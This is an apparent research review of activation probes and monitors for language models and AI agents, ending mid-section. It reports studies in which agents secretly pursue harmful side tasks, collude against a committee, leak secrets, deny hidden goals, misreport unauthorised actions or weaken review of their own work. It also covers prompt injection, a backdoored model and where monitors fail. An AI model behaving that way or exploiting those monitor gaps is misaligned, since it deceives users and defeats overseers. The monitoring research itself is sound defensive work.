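Propositional probes find the individual words of a statement in a model's activations, then match the ones that belong together. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt developed them in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024), using Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each of their texts described two people by country, job and a food they like, making six statements. With 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 jobs, 4,260 statements are possible. Training a probe for each would be impractical, but the statements are built from only 131 names, countries, foods and jobs.

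The method therefore uses one probe for each of the four lists. To get a direction for "Peru", the researchers average the activations at "Peru" over many texts and subtract the average for all countries. The country probe takes the dot product of a token's activation at layer 20 with each of the 16 country directions. It reports the country with the highest result, or no country if no result exceeds a threshold.

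The second step relies on binding IDs, the matching marks that models add to words that belong together. A similarity score measures how well the marks at two tokens match. For "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", the lookup goes like this:

1. The name probe finds Greg and Laura, and the job probe finds "nurse" and "physicist".
2. The lookup scores "nurse" against each name and picks the better match, Greg.
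3. Because "nurse" came from the job probe, the relation must be WorksAs, so the output is WorksAs(Greg, nurse).
4. The lookup repeats this for "physicist".

### Finding the binding subspace

To compute the similarity score, the researchers need to know which directions in the activations carry the marks. They find these directions by erasing the marks and testing what restores them, using texts such as "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore."

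They first move John's and Mary's marks to the midpoint between the two, and do the same for the countries. The model can no longer tell who lives where, so it gives the right country a probability of about 0.5. They then add a small vector x to John's activation and subtract it from Mary's, and add another vector y to Spain's and subtract it from Singapore's. If the model treats x and y as matching marks, the probability of the right answer rises. Call that probability F. For small vectors,

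F(x, y) ≈ 0.5 + xᵀHy

H is a grid of 5,120 by 5,120 numbers. Each entry measures how much F changes when one number in the person's activation and one number in the country's activation change together. These entries are second derivatives, so H is called a Hessian. A singular value decomposition ranks the directions in H by their influence, and the researchers keep the 50 strongest. The calculation takes about five hours but is needed only once per model.

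The similarity of the activations a and b at two tokens is then

d(a, b) = s₁²(u₁ · a)(u₁ · b) + … + s₅₀²(u₅₀ · a)(u₅₀ · b)

where u₁ to u₅₀ are the 50 directions and s₁ to s₅₀ are their strengths. This is a bilinear decoder that takes both of its inputs from the text. It can compare any two tokens, even if the words are on none of the lists.

The model uses these directions. In texts about three people, Feng and colleagues swapped only this part of two people's activations, and the model swapped their countries. This worked for the third person too, although the researchers had computed the Hessian from texts about only two people. A subspace trained directly to make such swaps could exchange the first two people, but not the second and third. With that subspace, the propositional probes got at most 1% of texts completely right.

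### How accurate are the decoded statements?

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on texts that followed a fixed template, then tested them on stories that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote from similar facts and on Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they also asked the model about each fact and allowed only answers from the lists. An exact match means the output contains all six correct statements and no others. Overlap is the number of statements in both the output and the correct set, divided by the number in at least one of them.

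| Text | Exact match: probe | Exact match: asking | Overlap: probe | Overlap: asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates with a prompt injection | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Stories with a prompt injection | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Spanish stories with a prompt injection | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
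| Spanish stories, backdoored model | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |

Exact match is a strict standard, since one wrongly decoded statement makes the whole text count as a failure. If errors were independent, an exact match of 0.55 would mean that each statement was decoded correctly about 91% of the time.

Much of the loss on stories comes from failures to recognise the words. The probes found the complete set of names in 99% of stories, countries in 92%, jobs in 88% and foods in 85%. If these errors were independent, all four sets would be right in 68% of stories, so even perfect binding would not have raised the exact-match rate above that. The stories and translations weren't entirely new to the probes, because the researchers had set the thresholds using other examples of both.

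Placing the prompt injection "Always answer the opposite" before the text made the model's answers much less accurate but barely changed the probe's output. The position matters because an instruction placed after the text could not have affected the activations at the earlier words.

For the backdoor test, the researchers fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers to questions about Spanish texts. Asking the model then produced no correct statements, while the probe still reached an overlap of 0.68. But the fine-tuning also lowered the probe's exact match from 0.26 to 0.09.

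The third test concerned gender bias. A text might say that a nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, then that the person living in Canada is female. To find the CEO's gender, the probe checks whether "CEO" more closely matches "male" or "female". Dai and colleagues estimated from the original charts that, when the text contradicted the stereotype, the model's answers were right 56% of the time and the probe's 83%. When the text fitted the stereotype, they estimated 100% for the model's answers and 93% for the probe's. The probe was less biased than the answers, but its remaining bias suggests that stereotypes also affect how the model binds the words.

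In all three tests, the text states the facts, so a second model could have read them without the activations. The probes would be most valuable to a monitor if they could also decode something the text leaves out, such as a hidden plan, but these experiments don't test that.

### More people and other word orders

With three people in the text, the similarity score did not clearly separate the second from the third, although swapping their marks worked. Feng and colleagues suggest that some of the 50 directions may be unrelated to binding and add noise to the score. They warn that the method may be too noisy for texts about more than two entities, which would rule out using it on most transcripts.

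Extra words between a name and its country did not reduce accuracy, and the probes also worked on "Alice and Bob live in France and Germany respectively". But exact match fell to 44% when the countries came in the opposite order to the names, as when a text introduces Alice and Bob, then says where "the latter" lives before it says where "the former" does. Random binding would have scored 25% and binding purely by order 0%, so the marks seem to reflect both meaning and order.

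In 78% of the failures, the probe assigned both countries to the same person. Forcing it to assign one country to each person raised the exact-match rate to 76%. A monitor couldn't use that fix, because the same AI agent may delete several files in one transcript.

### When the model gets the binding wrong by itself

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) studied ordinary mistakes rather than deliberate attempts to make the model answer wrongly, such as the injection and the backdoor. They gave 16 models a list of eight entities, each paired with a one-word task, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one entity's task. A linear probe read the activation at the end of the question and predicted the right task.

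The probe was right on about 32% of the questions that the models answered wrongly, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight listed tasks at random. This average covers 14 models and excludes the two most accurate, which made too few errors to measure. The results ranged from 8% for Pythia-410M to 65% for OPT-1.3B. So the right answer can sometimes be decoded from the activations when the model answers wrongly, but in most cases the probe was wrong too.

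A probe could have done better than chance by favouring tasks near the end of the list. To rule this out, the researchers kept the list fixed and asked about each entity in turn. The probe's answer changed with the question in 15 of the 16 models.

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026), a similar probe did better on Qwen2.5-3B. Each text gave one value to each of two keys, such as "apple" and "banana", and the model had to name the first value after some filler. When the model named a wrong value, the probe found the right one 74% of the time with 256 tokens of filler, and 39% with 512. The paper compares this with a 2% chance of guessing correctly among about 50 possible words. But the text assigns only two of those words to keys, so a probe that recognised both and picked one at random would score 50%. Compared with 50%, the result is modest at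 256 tokens and poor at 512.

Disagreement between the probe and the model's answer can serve as a warning that the answer is wrong. Ravulapalli and colleagues scored each answer by the probe's confidence, making the score positive if the probe agreed with the answer and negative if it did not. This score separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own confidence did, with an AUROC 0.079 higher on average. The probe's confidence alone gave no clear improvement.

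But a simple measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers worked about as well, and it needs no probe. The disagreement score was 0.025 better on average, which could be chance, though it did do better on the two most accurate models.

### Repairing the answer

The probe's reading can also correct the model. To the activation at the end of the question, Ravulapalli and colleagues added a vector pointing from the task the model had named towards the one the probe had decoded. If the two tasks were the same, they left the activation unchanged. The method never uses the correct answer. These tests used six pairs and 256 tokens of code-like filler.

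| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.323 | 0.752 | 67% | 93% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.323 | 0.693 | 65% | 79% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.487 | 0.760 | 63% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.472 | 29% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.320 | 0.415 | 31% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.247 | 0.287 | 10% | 86% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 0.887 | 0.907 | 38% | 97% |
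| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.890 | 0.897 | 52% | 94% |

Accuracy rose by 0.168 on average, but by at most 0.02 in the two models that were already good at the task. Random vectors of the same size repaired only 2% to 18% of the errors. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, even pointing the vector at the correct task repaired no more than 18% of the errors, so a better probe would hardly have helped in that model.

Restating the binding in the text can also correct a model's answer. When Ravulapalli and colleagues put the probe's reading before the question, accuracy rose by 0.205 on average across six models, although OLMo-2-7B-Instruct got slightly worse. When Karim and colleagues repeated the true pairing every 128 tokens, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 right answers out of 400. That result shows how much distance contributes to the errors, but repeating the true pairing requires already knowing the answer.

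Steering a model does not always fix its errors, even when a probe can decode the right answer accurately. In *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a probe separated hazardous from benign clinical cases with an AUROC of 0.982. But one steering method corrected none of the model's errors, and another corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards but undid 4 of 65 correct detections.

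### Does a correct probe mean the model lost the answer?

These results don't show that information about the right answer is lost between the model's activations and its output. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) explain why in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Suppose a model always scores answer A at 0, and scores answer B at −1 when B is right and at −2 when A is right. It will always answer A, but the information about which answer is right is still in B's output score.

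The test used Pythia-1.4B, with six pairs and wordings absent from training. When the model answered incorrectly, a decoder that read the final activation was right 14.0% of the time, and one that read only the model's scores for the 25 possible tasks was right 18.1% of the time. Both results were close to the 16.7% expected from picking one of the six listed tasks at random. There was no detectable difference in overall performance between the two decoders.

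In *Legible Failures*, the probe had recovered 64% of the same model's errors. That probe read a middle layer and was trained and tested on the same wording, so either difference could explain the drop. It is important to find out which one does, because a monitor would constantly encounter new wordings.

Changes to a binding are also harder to read. Ravulapalli and colleagues found that the probe did little better than guessing on the model's errors when a later instruction had overwritten the binding, or when the binding applied only in part of the text. Ravulapalli and Chadha's follow-up used texts about objects moving between boxes. Its probes recovered the boxes' original contents 54% to 87% of the time, but their current contents at most 29% of the time. A probe like this could report that a user still owns a file after the user has given it away.

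Probes also go out of date. As Olmo-3-7B went through 2,400 steps of training on code, the accuracy of a probe fitted at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714. With refitting, it fell only to 0.792. An operator would need to check the monitor again after every model update.

### What would it take to decode roles?

Propositional probes don't have to work out who fills which role, because a country, food or job determines both the relation and which side of it the person is on. In "the doctor treated the nurse", the words "doctor" and "nurse" alone don't show who treated whom. The similarity score doesn't either, because d(doctor, nurse) always equals d(nurse, doctor). The lookup also couldn't distinguish between two relations that both link a person to a country. If Greg was born in Peru and lives in Italy, it would output LivesIn for both countries.

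Feng and colleagues name role-filler binding and changes of state as future work. An extension to roles could start with a probe for actions such as "delete", "send" and "deceive", since the type of participant no longer gives the relation away. It could then compare each participant with the event instead of comparing the participants with each other:

score for role r = aᵀH_r e

Here a is the activation at the participant's token, e is the activation at a token where the event is complete, and each role r has its own grid H_r. For "the model deceives the user", the agent grid should score "model" higher, and the patient grid should score "user" higher. The existing lookup always assigns an attribute to somebody, so it would also need a way to leave a role empty for sentences like "the backup was deleted", which names no agent.

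H_r is hard to find. The Hessian method would have to erase the roles until the model could only guess who did the treating, then look for changes that restored the answer. This requires knowing which tokens carry the roles. McCoy and colleagues could rarely change a word's role by editing only that word's token, and Dawlah and colleagues' role pushes did not change who the model treated as the agent. If no small change affects the answer, the Hessian is zero and gives no information about H_r.

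The alternative is to train H_r on labelled examples. Feng and colleagues avoided this for their own score because they expected a trained score to capture only the kinds of binding in its training data. Dai and colleagues later trained a decoder on labelled examples, and it scored 94% on the texts that contradicted gender stereotypes, compared with about 83% for the Hessian method. But they trained it on the same sentence template as those texts, with different entities. When they tried their approach on real documents, it worked best on those that resembled the training set.

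A role decoder might not need a fixed list of participants. The monitor has the transcript, so it could take the activation at any name, file or address in it and score that participant. This wouldn't work for a participant that is represented in the model's activations but doesn't appear in the transcript.

Even a probe that decoded the roles correctly would not show whether the model plans the event or has only read about it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers calls propositional probes suggestive but "highly regimented and far from open-ended". He also points out that probing suits beliefs better than goals, because it needs examples with known answers. The texts about Greg and Laura state the facts, so researchers can take the labels from the texts. To label a plan, they need independent evidence of what the model intends.

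As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full independent replication of propositional probes, or an extension to agents and patients. The original researchers repeated their experiments on Llama-2-13B-chat with mostly similar results, but that model is closely related to the one they used first. The gender-bias comparison by Dai and colleagues seems to be the only later test of the method by another group. Dawlah and colleagues call propositional probes the closest earlier work to their own, but did not try to decode whole statements.

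## What do activation monitors of AI agents detect today?

Current activation monitors score a message or step for one kind of harm, such as leaking a secret or working on a hidden task. They don't output who did what to whom. At low false positive rates, some catch far more harmful steps than monitors that read the text. But they raise alarms for harmless cases that resemble the harm, and they add little once the AI agent has written down its plan.

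### AUROC and recall at a fixed false positive rate

AUROC measures only how often a harmful case scores above a harmless one. To measure how well a monitor works as an alarm, researchers use recall at a 1% false positive rate. They set the threshold so that at most 1% of harmless cases reach it, then calculate the share of harmful cases that do.

A monitor with a high AUROC can have almost any recall when few false alarms are allowed. Suppose a test has 100 harmful steps and 1,000 harmless ones, and a monitor may flag at most 1% of the harmless steps, or ten. If a monitor scores 20 harmless steps above every harmful step and the other 980 below, its AUROC is 0.98. But its recall is 0%, because a threshold low enough to catch any harmful step would also flag those 20 harmless ones. If another monitor scores 98 harmful steps above every harmless step and the other two below every harmless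 step, its AUROC is also 0.98, but its recall is 98%.

Real monitors can also rank differently on AUROC and on the share of harmful cases they catch at a fixed false-alarm rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports that a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 caught 64.2% of the harmful cases on one benchmark when its threshold allowed 5% false alarms. On another benchmark, a monitor with a lower AUROC of 0.935 caught 71.9% at the same false-alarm rate.

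Measuring a low false positive rate also takes many harmless cases. One test in the same paper had only 23 independent harmless cases. A monitor that flagged 10% of harmless cases would still flag none of those 23 about 9% of the time, so the paper doesn't count the measured rate of zero as a success.

### One score per token, then one score overall

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind probes that Google has deployed in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes run on users' prompts, not on the transcripts of AI agents, but many monitors of AI agents have the same structure, in which a linear probe or small neural network turns each token's activation into a number and a rule combines the numbers into one score.

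The choice of rule matters most in long texts. Suppose that 100 harmful tokens score 5 each, in a prompt of 900,000 tokens where all the others score −1. The average is −0.9993, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but then a single odd token can set off the alarm. Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise that computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. They trained these probes only on short prompts and tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, among others:

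| Classifier | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | False alarms on harmless conversations about security | Attacks missed in long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 8.2% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 75.4% | 1.7% |
| Chosen probe, highest window | 1.2% | 11.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.7% | 19.7% | 6.1% |

The chosen probe had a weighted error of 2.64% across all the tests, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The weighting counted false alarms on ordinary prompts most heavily. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Sending the 8% of prompts with intermediate probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide.

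None of these rules outputs roles, and averaging loses them if the model marks roles by adding a vector at each participant's token. Keeping the highest score avoids that problem but still produces a single number, which doesn't identify the participants.

### Asking the AI agent about each step

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes that detect statements the model believes to be false. To monitor an AI agent, they make two copies of the transcript after each step and append the same question to both, such as "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" They add the answer "No." to one copy and "Yes." to the other. Because "No." is a lie if the agent is pursuing a hidden task, they use the difference between the probe's scores for the two copies to monitor the agent.

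The test used 628 computing tasks from the BashArena benchmark. In some runs, the AI agent's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the task, also told it to secretly do something harmful, such as download malware or leak passwords. The table compares the probe with two text monitors on the same steps. One is Claude Haiku 5.5, and the other is the agent's own model reading the agent's transcript.

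| AI agent | Probe: AUROC | Haiku: AUROC | Probe: recall at 1% | Haiku: recall at 1% | Own model: recall at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.980 | 0.976 | 73% | 35% | 42% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.972 | 0.967 | 66% | 51% | No alarms |
| Kimi K3 | 0.991 | 0.967 | 92% | 48% | 76% |

On Qwen3.5-397B, the probe's AUROC was only 0.004 higher than Haiku's, but it caught twice as many harmful steps. Coarse scores at the top of the scale help explain why monitors with similar AUROCs can catch such different numbers of harmful steps. Nemotron-3 Ultra gave more than 1% of the harmless steps the highest possible score, so no threshold could keep its false positive rate at 1%.

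The probe in the table measures how activations vary together across tokens. This involves multiplying activations, as a decoder for tensor products would, so the probe is not linear. This helped a lot in some models and not in others. On SHADE-Arena, a similar benchmark, it caught 64.5% of Kimi K3's harmful steps at a 1% false positive rate, while a set of linear probes caught 16.4%. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, it caught 29.1% and the linear probes caught 45.6%. Text monitors also did better than the probe in some cases. GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1% of Kimi K3's harmful steps by reading its transcripts.

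The comparison favours the probes in one way, because activations can reflect the system prompt with the hidden task, while the text monitors saw neither that prompt nor the AI agent's reasoning. A probe could therefore score well partly by detecting the instruction to do the hidden task. Counting steps as harmless until the AI agent started on that task gives some protection against this. But the researchers pooled those steps with steps from honest runs, so the results don't show how well the probe distinguishes an AI agent that has started the task from one that has only received the instruction.

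Recall here is also a share of steps, not of attacks. Every step after the hidden task begins counts as harmful, including routine ones.

The probe outputs a single score for falsehood. The word "you" in the question determines whose conduct the score is about, so the probe doesn't have to identify who acted. It also can't identify whose passwords leaked or who received them.

### Scoring a call before the model writes it

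Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested whether a probe can flag harmful text before an agent writes it. In the test, one AI agent holds a secret, such as a password-like token for deploying software, and has a rule never to share it. A second agent asks for the secret over a shared channel for up to 20 rounds. The first agent often refuses, then sometimes gives in.

A linear probe reads the activation at the last token of the input, just before the model starts to write. On new runs with Qwen3-32B, it separated calls that leaked the secret from calls that didn't with an AUROC of 0.98, comparing only calls from the same scenario and round. With the threshold set to flag 5% of calls in runs where nobody asked for the secret, it caught 31 of 38 leaks (82%) and flagged 5.5% of calls in runs where the agent never gave in. Because leaks were rare, only 24% of the flagged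 calls were leaks.

In Raghav's development runs, the probe predicted leaks well only when they were imminent. Its AUROC was 0.96 for whether the current call would leak, 0.75 for whether the next call would, and 0.53, close to chance, for whether the run would ever contain a leak.

A commercial text monitor called Jev, which had no training on this task, caught 26% of the leaks at a similar rate of false alarms. But a simple classifier that counted the words in the latest message, trained on the same examples as the probe, reached an AUROC of 0.96 in the test runs, close to the probe's 0.98. The classifier caught fewer leaks than the probe at the same flag rate, so the activations provided some extra information, but most of the probe's lead over Jev came from training. The classifier's success also shows that this test depends little on roles. Ignoring word order hardly mattered because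 the same AI agent always holds the secret and the other always asks for it.

The probe mostly detects that a disclosure is coming, whether or not the AI agent is allowed to make it. When Raghav changed the rule to permit sharing and replayed the leaking calls, the probe's median score didn't change. In new runs, the score crossed the threshold for at least 97% of disclosures made right after the agent read the secret, whether they were permitted or not. At other times, it crossed the threshold for 61% of forbidden disclosures and 33% of permitted ones.

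The probe's label also doesn't depend on the recipient, so any output that contains the secret counts as a leak. In two runs, the AI agent only wrote the secret back into the protected file it came from, which the rule allowed, but this still counted as a leak.

### Told to collude, or decided to?

Several AI agents can also work together secretly against the people they serve. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) introduced NARCBench, a benchmark for detecting this, along with a probe. The probe computes a score for each AI agent,

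s_i = z̄_i · d

where z̄_i is the average of that AI agent's activations and d is a direction that separates colluding from honest AI agents. It then combines the scores into one for the group. In its main tests, its AUROC was close to 1.

In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) identified three flaws in this kind of test. They used committees of three to eight copies of Qwen3-14B, which discuss a case for four rounds and then vote between two options. Some members receive a private instruction to steer the committee towards the worse option without being noticed. If two or more members receive this instruction, they can also message each other privately.

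**A committee's vote can reveal successful collusion.** After the vote, a rule that flags any vote for the worse option detects successful collusion with an AUROC of 0.990, without reading activations. The rule detects nothing before the vote, so Mohsin and Rahman scored every collusion attempt at that point, whether or not it later succeeded.

Only the colluders received the instruction to collude, so a probe could do well by detecting the instruction alone. To test this, Mohsin and Rahman added "decliners", who receive the same instruction plus a note saying they have decided not to take part. A probe trained with the NARCBench method could not tell colluders from decliners (AUROC 0.46). Their reconstruction of another published method, which detects unusual activations, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of decliners.

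**Text monitors had little evidence of collusion to read.** In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the worse option in public before the vote. The best monitor of public positions that the researchers could build caught 5% of all attempts at a 1% false positive rate. A probe may therefore beat such a monitor only because it has access to an instruction that the public discussion doesn't contain.

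The harmless cases also included members who coordinated honestly in private, members who openly said they preferred the worse option, and committees under open pressure to save money. The researchers trained one probe with all these look-alikes among its harmless examples. They trained another, the decision probe, on members who all received the same instruction and could choose whether to follow it.

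| Test | NARCBench method | Trained with look-alikes | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion attempts caught at a 1% false positive rate | 6% | 86% | 45% |
| AUROC, colluders against decliners | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the instruction and private messages removed | Not reported | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| AUROC, members who chose to join against those who refused | Not reported | 0.86 | 0.98 |

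After training with look-alikes, the probe reached an AUROC of 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the text that the model reads. The probe had therefore mostly detected the instruction and perhaps the note about declining. Removing this text also gave the probe unfamiliar input, which could explain part of the drop, but the decision probe kept more of its accuracy after the same change. With two other models and in a second task about reviewing code, the AUROC fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.80.

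The same probe flagged 90% of cases in which members acted on an instruction to collude and 5% of those in which they declined it. It also flagged 59% of cases in which members had the instruction but neither agreed to it in private nor voted for the worse option. The probe therefore seems to detect whether a member has an instruction it hasn't refused, more than whether the member has decided to act on it.

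The probes can also detect a goal that isn't in any instruction. Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal into some members' weights and gave every member an honest prompt. The probe trained with look-alikes separated these members from honestly trained ones at an AUROC of 0.995. At its old threshold, though, it also flagged 21% of committees whose members were all honestly trained. The decision probe flagged none of these committees, but it caught only 14% of those with the collusive goal. The high AUROC might also partly reflect traces of the wording in the colluders' training examples.

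### Which of these mistakes are about roles?

Only some of the look-alikes differ from the harmful case in who does what to whom. The comparison below is inferred from the studies' designs, since none of the studies sorted its errors this way.

| Harmful case | Look-alike | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks how to carry out an attack | A user asks how attackers breached Equifax in 2017 | Agent role, and whether the event is planned |
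| An AI agent posts a secret to the team | It writes the secret back to its own file | Recipient |
| Two members deceive a committee together | One member deceives it alone | Whether there is a second agent |
| A member accepts an instruction to collude | A member declines it | Whether the event is planned |
| Members privately push the worse option | Members privately check the evidence | The act |
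| An AI agent shares a forbidden secret | It shares a secret it is allowed to share | Permission |

A member who deceives alone still does harm, so Mohsin and Rahman left such cases out of the false positive rate. If a monitor labeled one of these cases as collusion, it would misidentify the participants, but the alarm would still be justified.

A monitor that decoded roles perfectly could still confuse a member who declines to collude with one who colludes. Anna's role does differ between "Ben invited Anna to collude", where she receives an invitation, and "Anna colluded with Ben", where she fills the agent role. But the instruction describes Anna as the one who steers the committee, whether or not she accepts it, so the decoder would find "Anna steers the committee" in both cases. To separate them, a monitor has to detect that Anna declined, or recognise that "Anna steers the committee"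 is an instruction and not her plan. The decision probe detects some of this difference, but its worst false alarms were for members who coordinated honestly. Mohsin and Rahman conclude that it responds more to agreement in private than to hidden intent.

A direct test for role errors would keep the participants and the act the same and swap who does it to whom. None of these studies appears to have done this. They usually fix the participant in advance. In Raghav's study and on NARCBench, each score concerns the AI agent whose activations the probe reads, while Hollinsworth and colleagues fix the participant with the word "you". This is enough to test whether the monitored model is doing harm, but not to tell whether the model is deceiving the user or the user is deceiving the model, or who would receive a file. A tool that translates activations into words wouldn't supply the missing roles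 either, since Dawlah and colleagues found little role information in the part of the activation that such a tool reads.

### When the text already has the answer

If an AI agent writes "I'll delete the user's backup before they notice", a text monitor can read who plans to do what to whom from the sentence. It can also quote the sentence to a human reviewer, whereas a probe gives only a score. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a paper on tools that describe activations in words, argues that, in general, reading activations can beat reading the transcript only on questions that the transcript doesn't settle.

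Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, tracked this comparison over the course of a task. Their tasks come in pairs that differ in one fact, such as a line in a policy, that determines whether the AI agent may take a critical action. They compared linear probes with a text classifier trained on the same cases and with a language model that read the AI agent's reasoning.

| Moment | What the monitor predicts | Result |
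|---|---|---|
| Just after the AI agent reads the deciding fact | An unauthorised action later | The probe's AUROC is 0.580, which is 0.034 above the text classifier and 0.065 above the reasoning monitor |
| Two actions before the violation | An unauthorised action | Text leads by 0.05 |
| After the reasoning, before the tool call | An unauthorised action now | The probe's AUROC is 0.941, and the reasoning monitor leads by 0.022 |

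Reading the activations gave an advantage only at the start, when no monitor did much better than guessing. By the time the probe became accurate, the plan was already in the text. At that point the probe flagged 84% to 98% of violations, depending on the model, but also 7% to 14% of critical actions that the AI agent had permission to take. Who does what to whom is the same in these permitted actions as in the violations, so decoding roles would not have removed the false alarms.

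Some activation monitors can only use information in the agent's transcript, because they read the activations of a different model. *AgentDecept* ran its agents on Gemini, then fed their transcripts to GLM-4.7-Flash and probed that model's activations. The probe could therefore detect a plan that Gemini never wrote down only through the plan's effects on Gemini's messages and actions. The probe again output labels that didn't identify the participants. A detector for falsification, concealment and equivocation combined had an AUROC of 0.943, and its recall was 35.9% at a threshold where 2% of neutral turns raised an alarm.

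Activations can add the most information when the text omits the plan or describes it falsely. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight models, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. On five of them, probes separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997. But a probe may not be necessary even here. Asking the model whether it had been truthful and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

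Fayyazi and colleagues found a similar advantage in predicting false reports. After taking an unauthorised action, some AI agents told the user they had not. When the agents were under no pressure to hide anything, a trained text classifier predicted these false reports better than the activations did, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.67. But when the researchers told the agents to keep permissions out of their reasoning, the activations outperformed the reasoning monitor by 0.16, though the uncertainty is large (95% interval 0.01 to 0.28).

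## How accurate would an alarm based on roles have to be?

If one transcript in 10,000 is harmful and an alarm catches 90% of those, its false positive rate has to be about 0.009% for half of its alarms to be correct. A role decoder that swaps the agent and the patient in 2% of events would have a far higher false positive rate, because a long transcript contains many events it could misread.

### One swap in most transcripts

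All the inputs to this arithmetic are assumptions:

| Assumed input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Events in a transcript | 50 | Illustration |
| Events decoded with agent and patient swapped | 2% | Roughly the error of Dawlah and colleagues' probes on short sentences with familiar participants |
| Harmless events per transcript that would look harmful if reversed | 5 | Illustration |
| Harmful transcripts | 1 in 10,000 | Illustration of a rare, serious harm |
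| Harmful transcripts caught | 90% | Optimistic for current monitors |
| Harmless transcripts flagged | 1% | The rate at which researchers often compare monitors |

If errors are independent, the decoder gets all 50 events right with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or 0.36. In the other 64% of transcripts, it swaps the roles in at least one event. To bring that down to 1%, it would have to swap roles in no more than one event in 5,000.

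Most swaps would do no damage, since "the user thanked the model" is harmless either way round. But swapping the roles in "the user deleted the model's draft" gives "the model deleted the user's draft", which could be a reason for an alarm. With five such events per transcript, a decoder that swaps roles 2% of the time would raise a false alarm on 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, of harmless transcripts. It would miss only 2% of the transcripts in which the harm lies in a single event.

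### Rare harm makes most alarms false

The share of alarms that are correct is called precision. If π is the share of transcripts that are harmful,

precision = π · recall / (π · recall + (1 − π) · false positive rate)

If 100 of a million transcripts are harmful, an alarm with 90% recall catches 90 of them. At a 1% false positive rate, it also flags 9,999 harmless ones, so 0.9% of its alarms are correct. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alarm, checking them all takes about 1,700 hours.

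The result depends heavily on the assumed share of harmful transcripts. With 90% recall, precision is:

| Harmful transcripts | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives | 0.009% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 65% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 47% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.3% | 50% |

The top row is realistic for some kinds of misconduct. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, found severe cases of AI agents weakening the review of their own work in 1.9% of the sessions in a public dataset, and severe cases of overstated success in 1.8%. These figures are estimates, because a language model applied the labels and a second one challenged every severe verdict. Deliberate sabotage is presumably much rarer, so an operator who wants to catch it is closer to the bottom row.

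With five reversible events per transcript, the role decoder would have a false alarm rate of 9.6%, and only one alarm in a thousand would be correct in the bottom row. To lower that rate to 0.009%, the decoder would have to swap the roles in no more than about one in 55,000 of those events.

Precision also depends on which harmless cases the monitor encounters. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors that read records of tool calls instead of activations. One had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were hijacked, only 7.6% of its alarms would be correct. This share would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they all resembled hijacked ones.

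According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), the number of cases that people can review sets the false positive rate. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends choosing a threshold the same way. If reviewers can check 1,000 alarms per million transcripts and 90 are correct, the other 910 can be false, which is a false positive rate of about 0.09%. Operators rarely start from a target precision instead.

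A role decoder also needs graded scores to meet such a limit. If it outputs only "yes" or "no", it has the same problem as Nemotron-3 Ultra's coarse scores, and no threshold can reduce its false alarms without stopping every alarm.

### When errors are not independent

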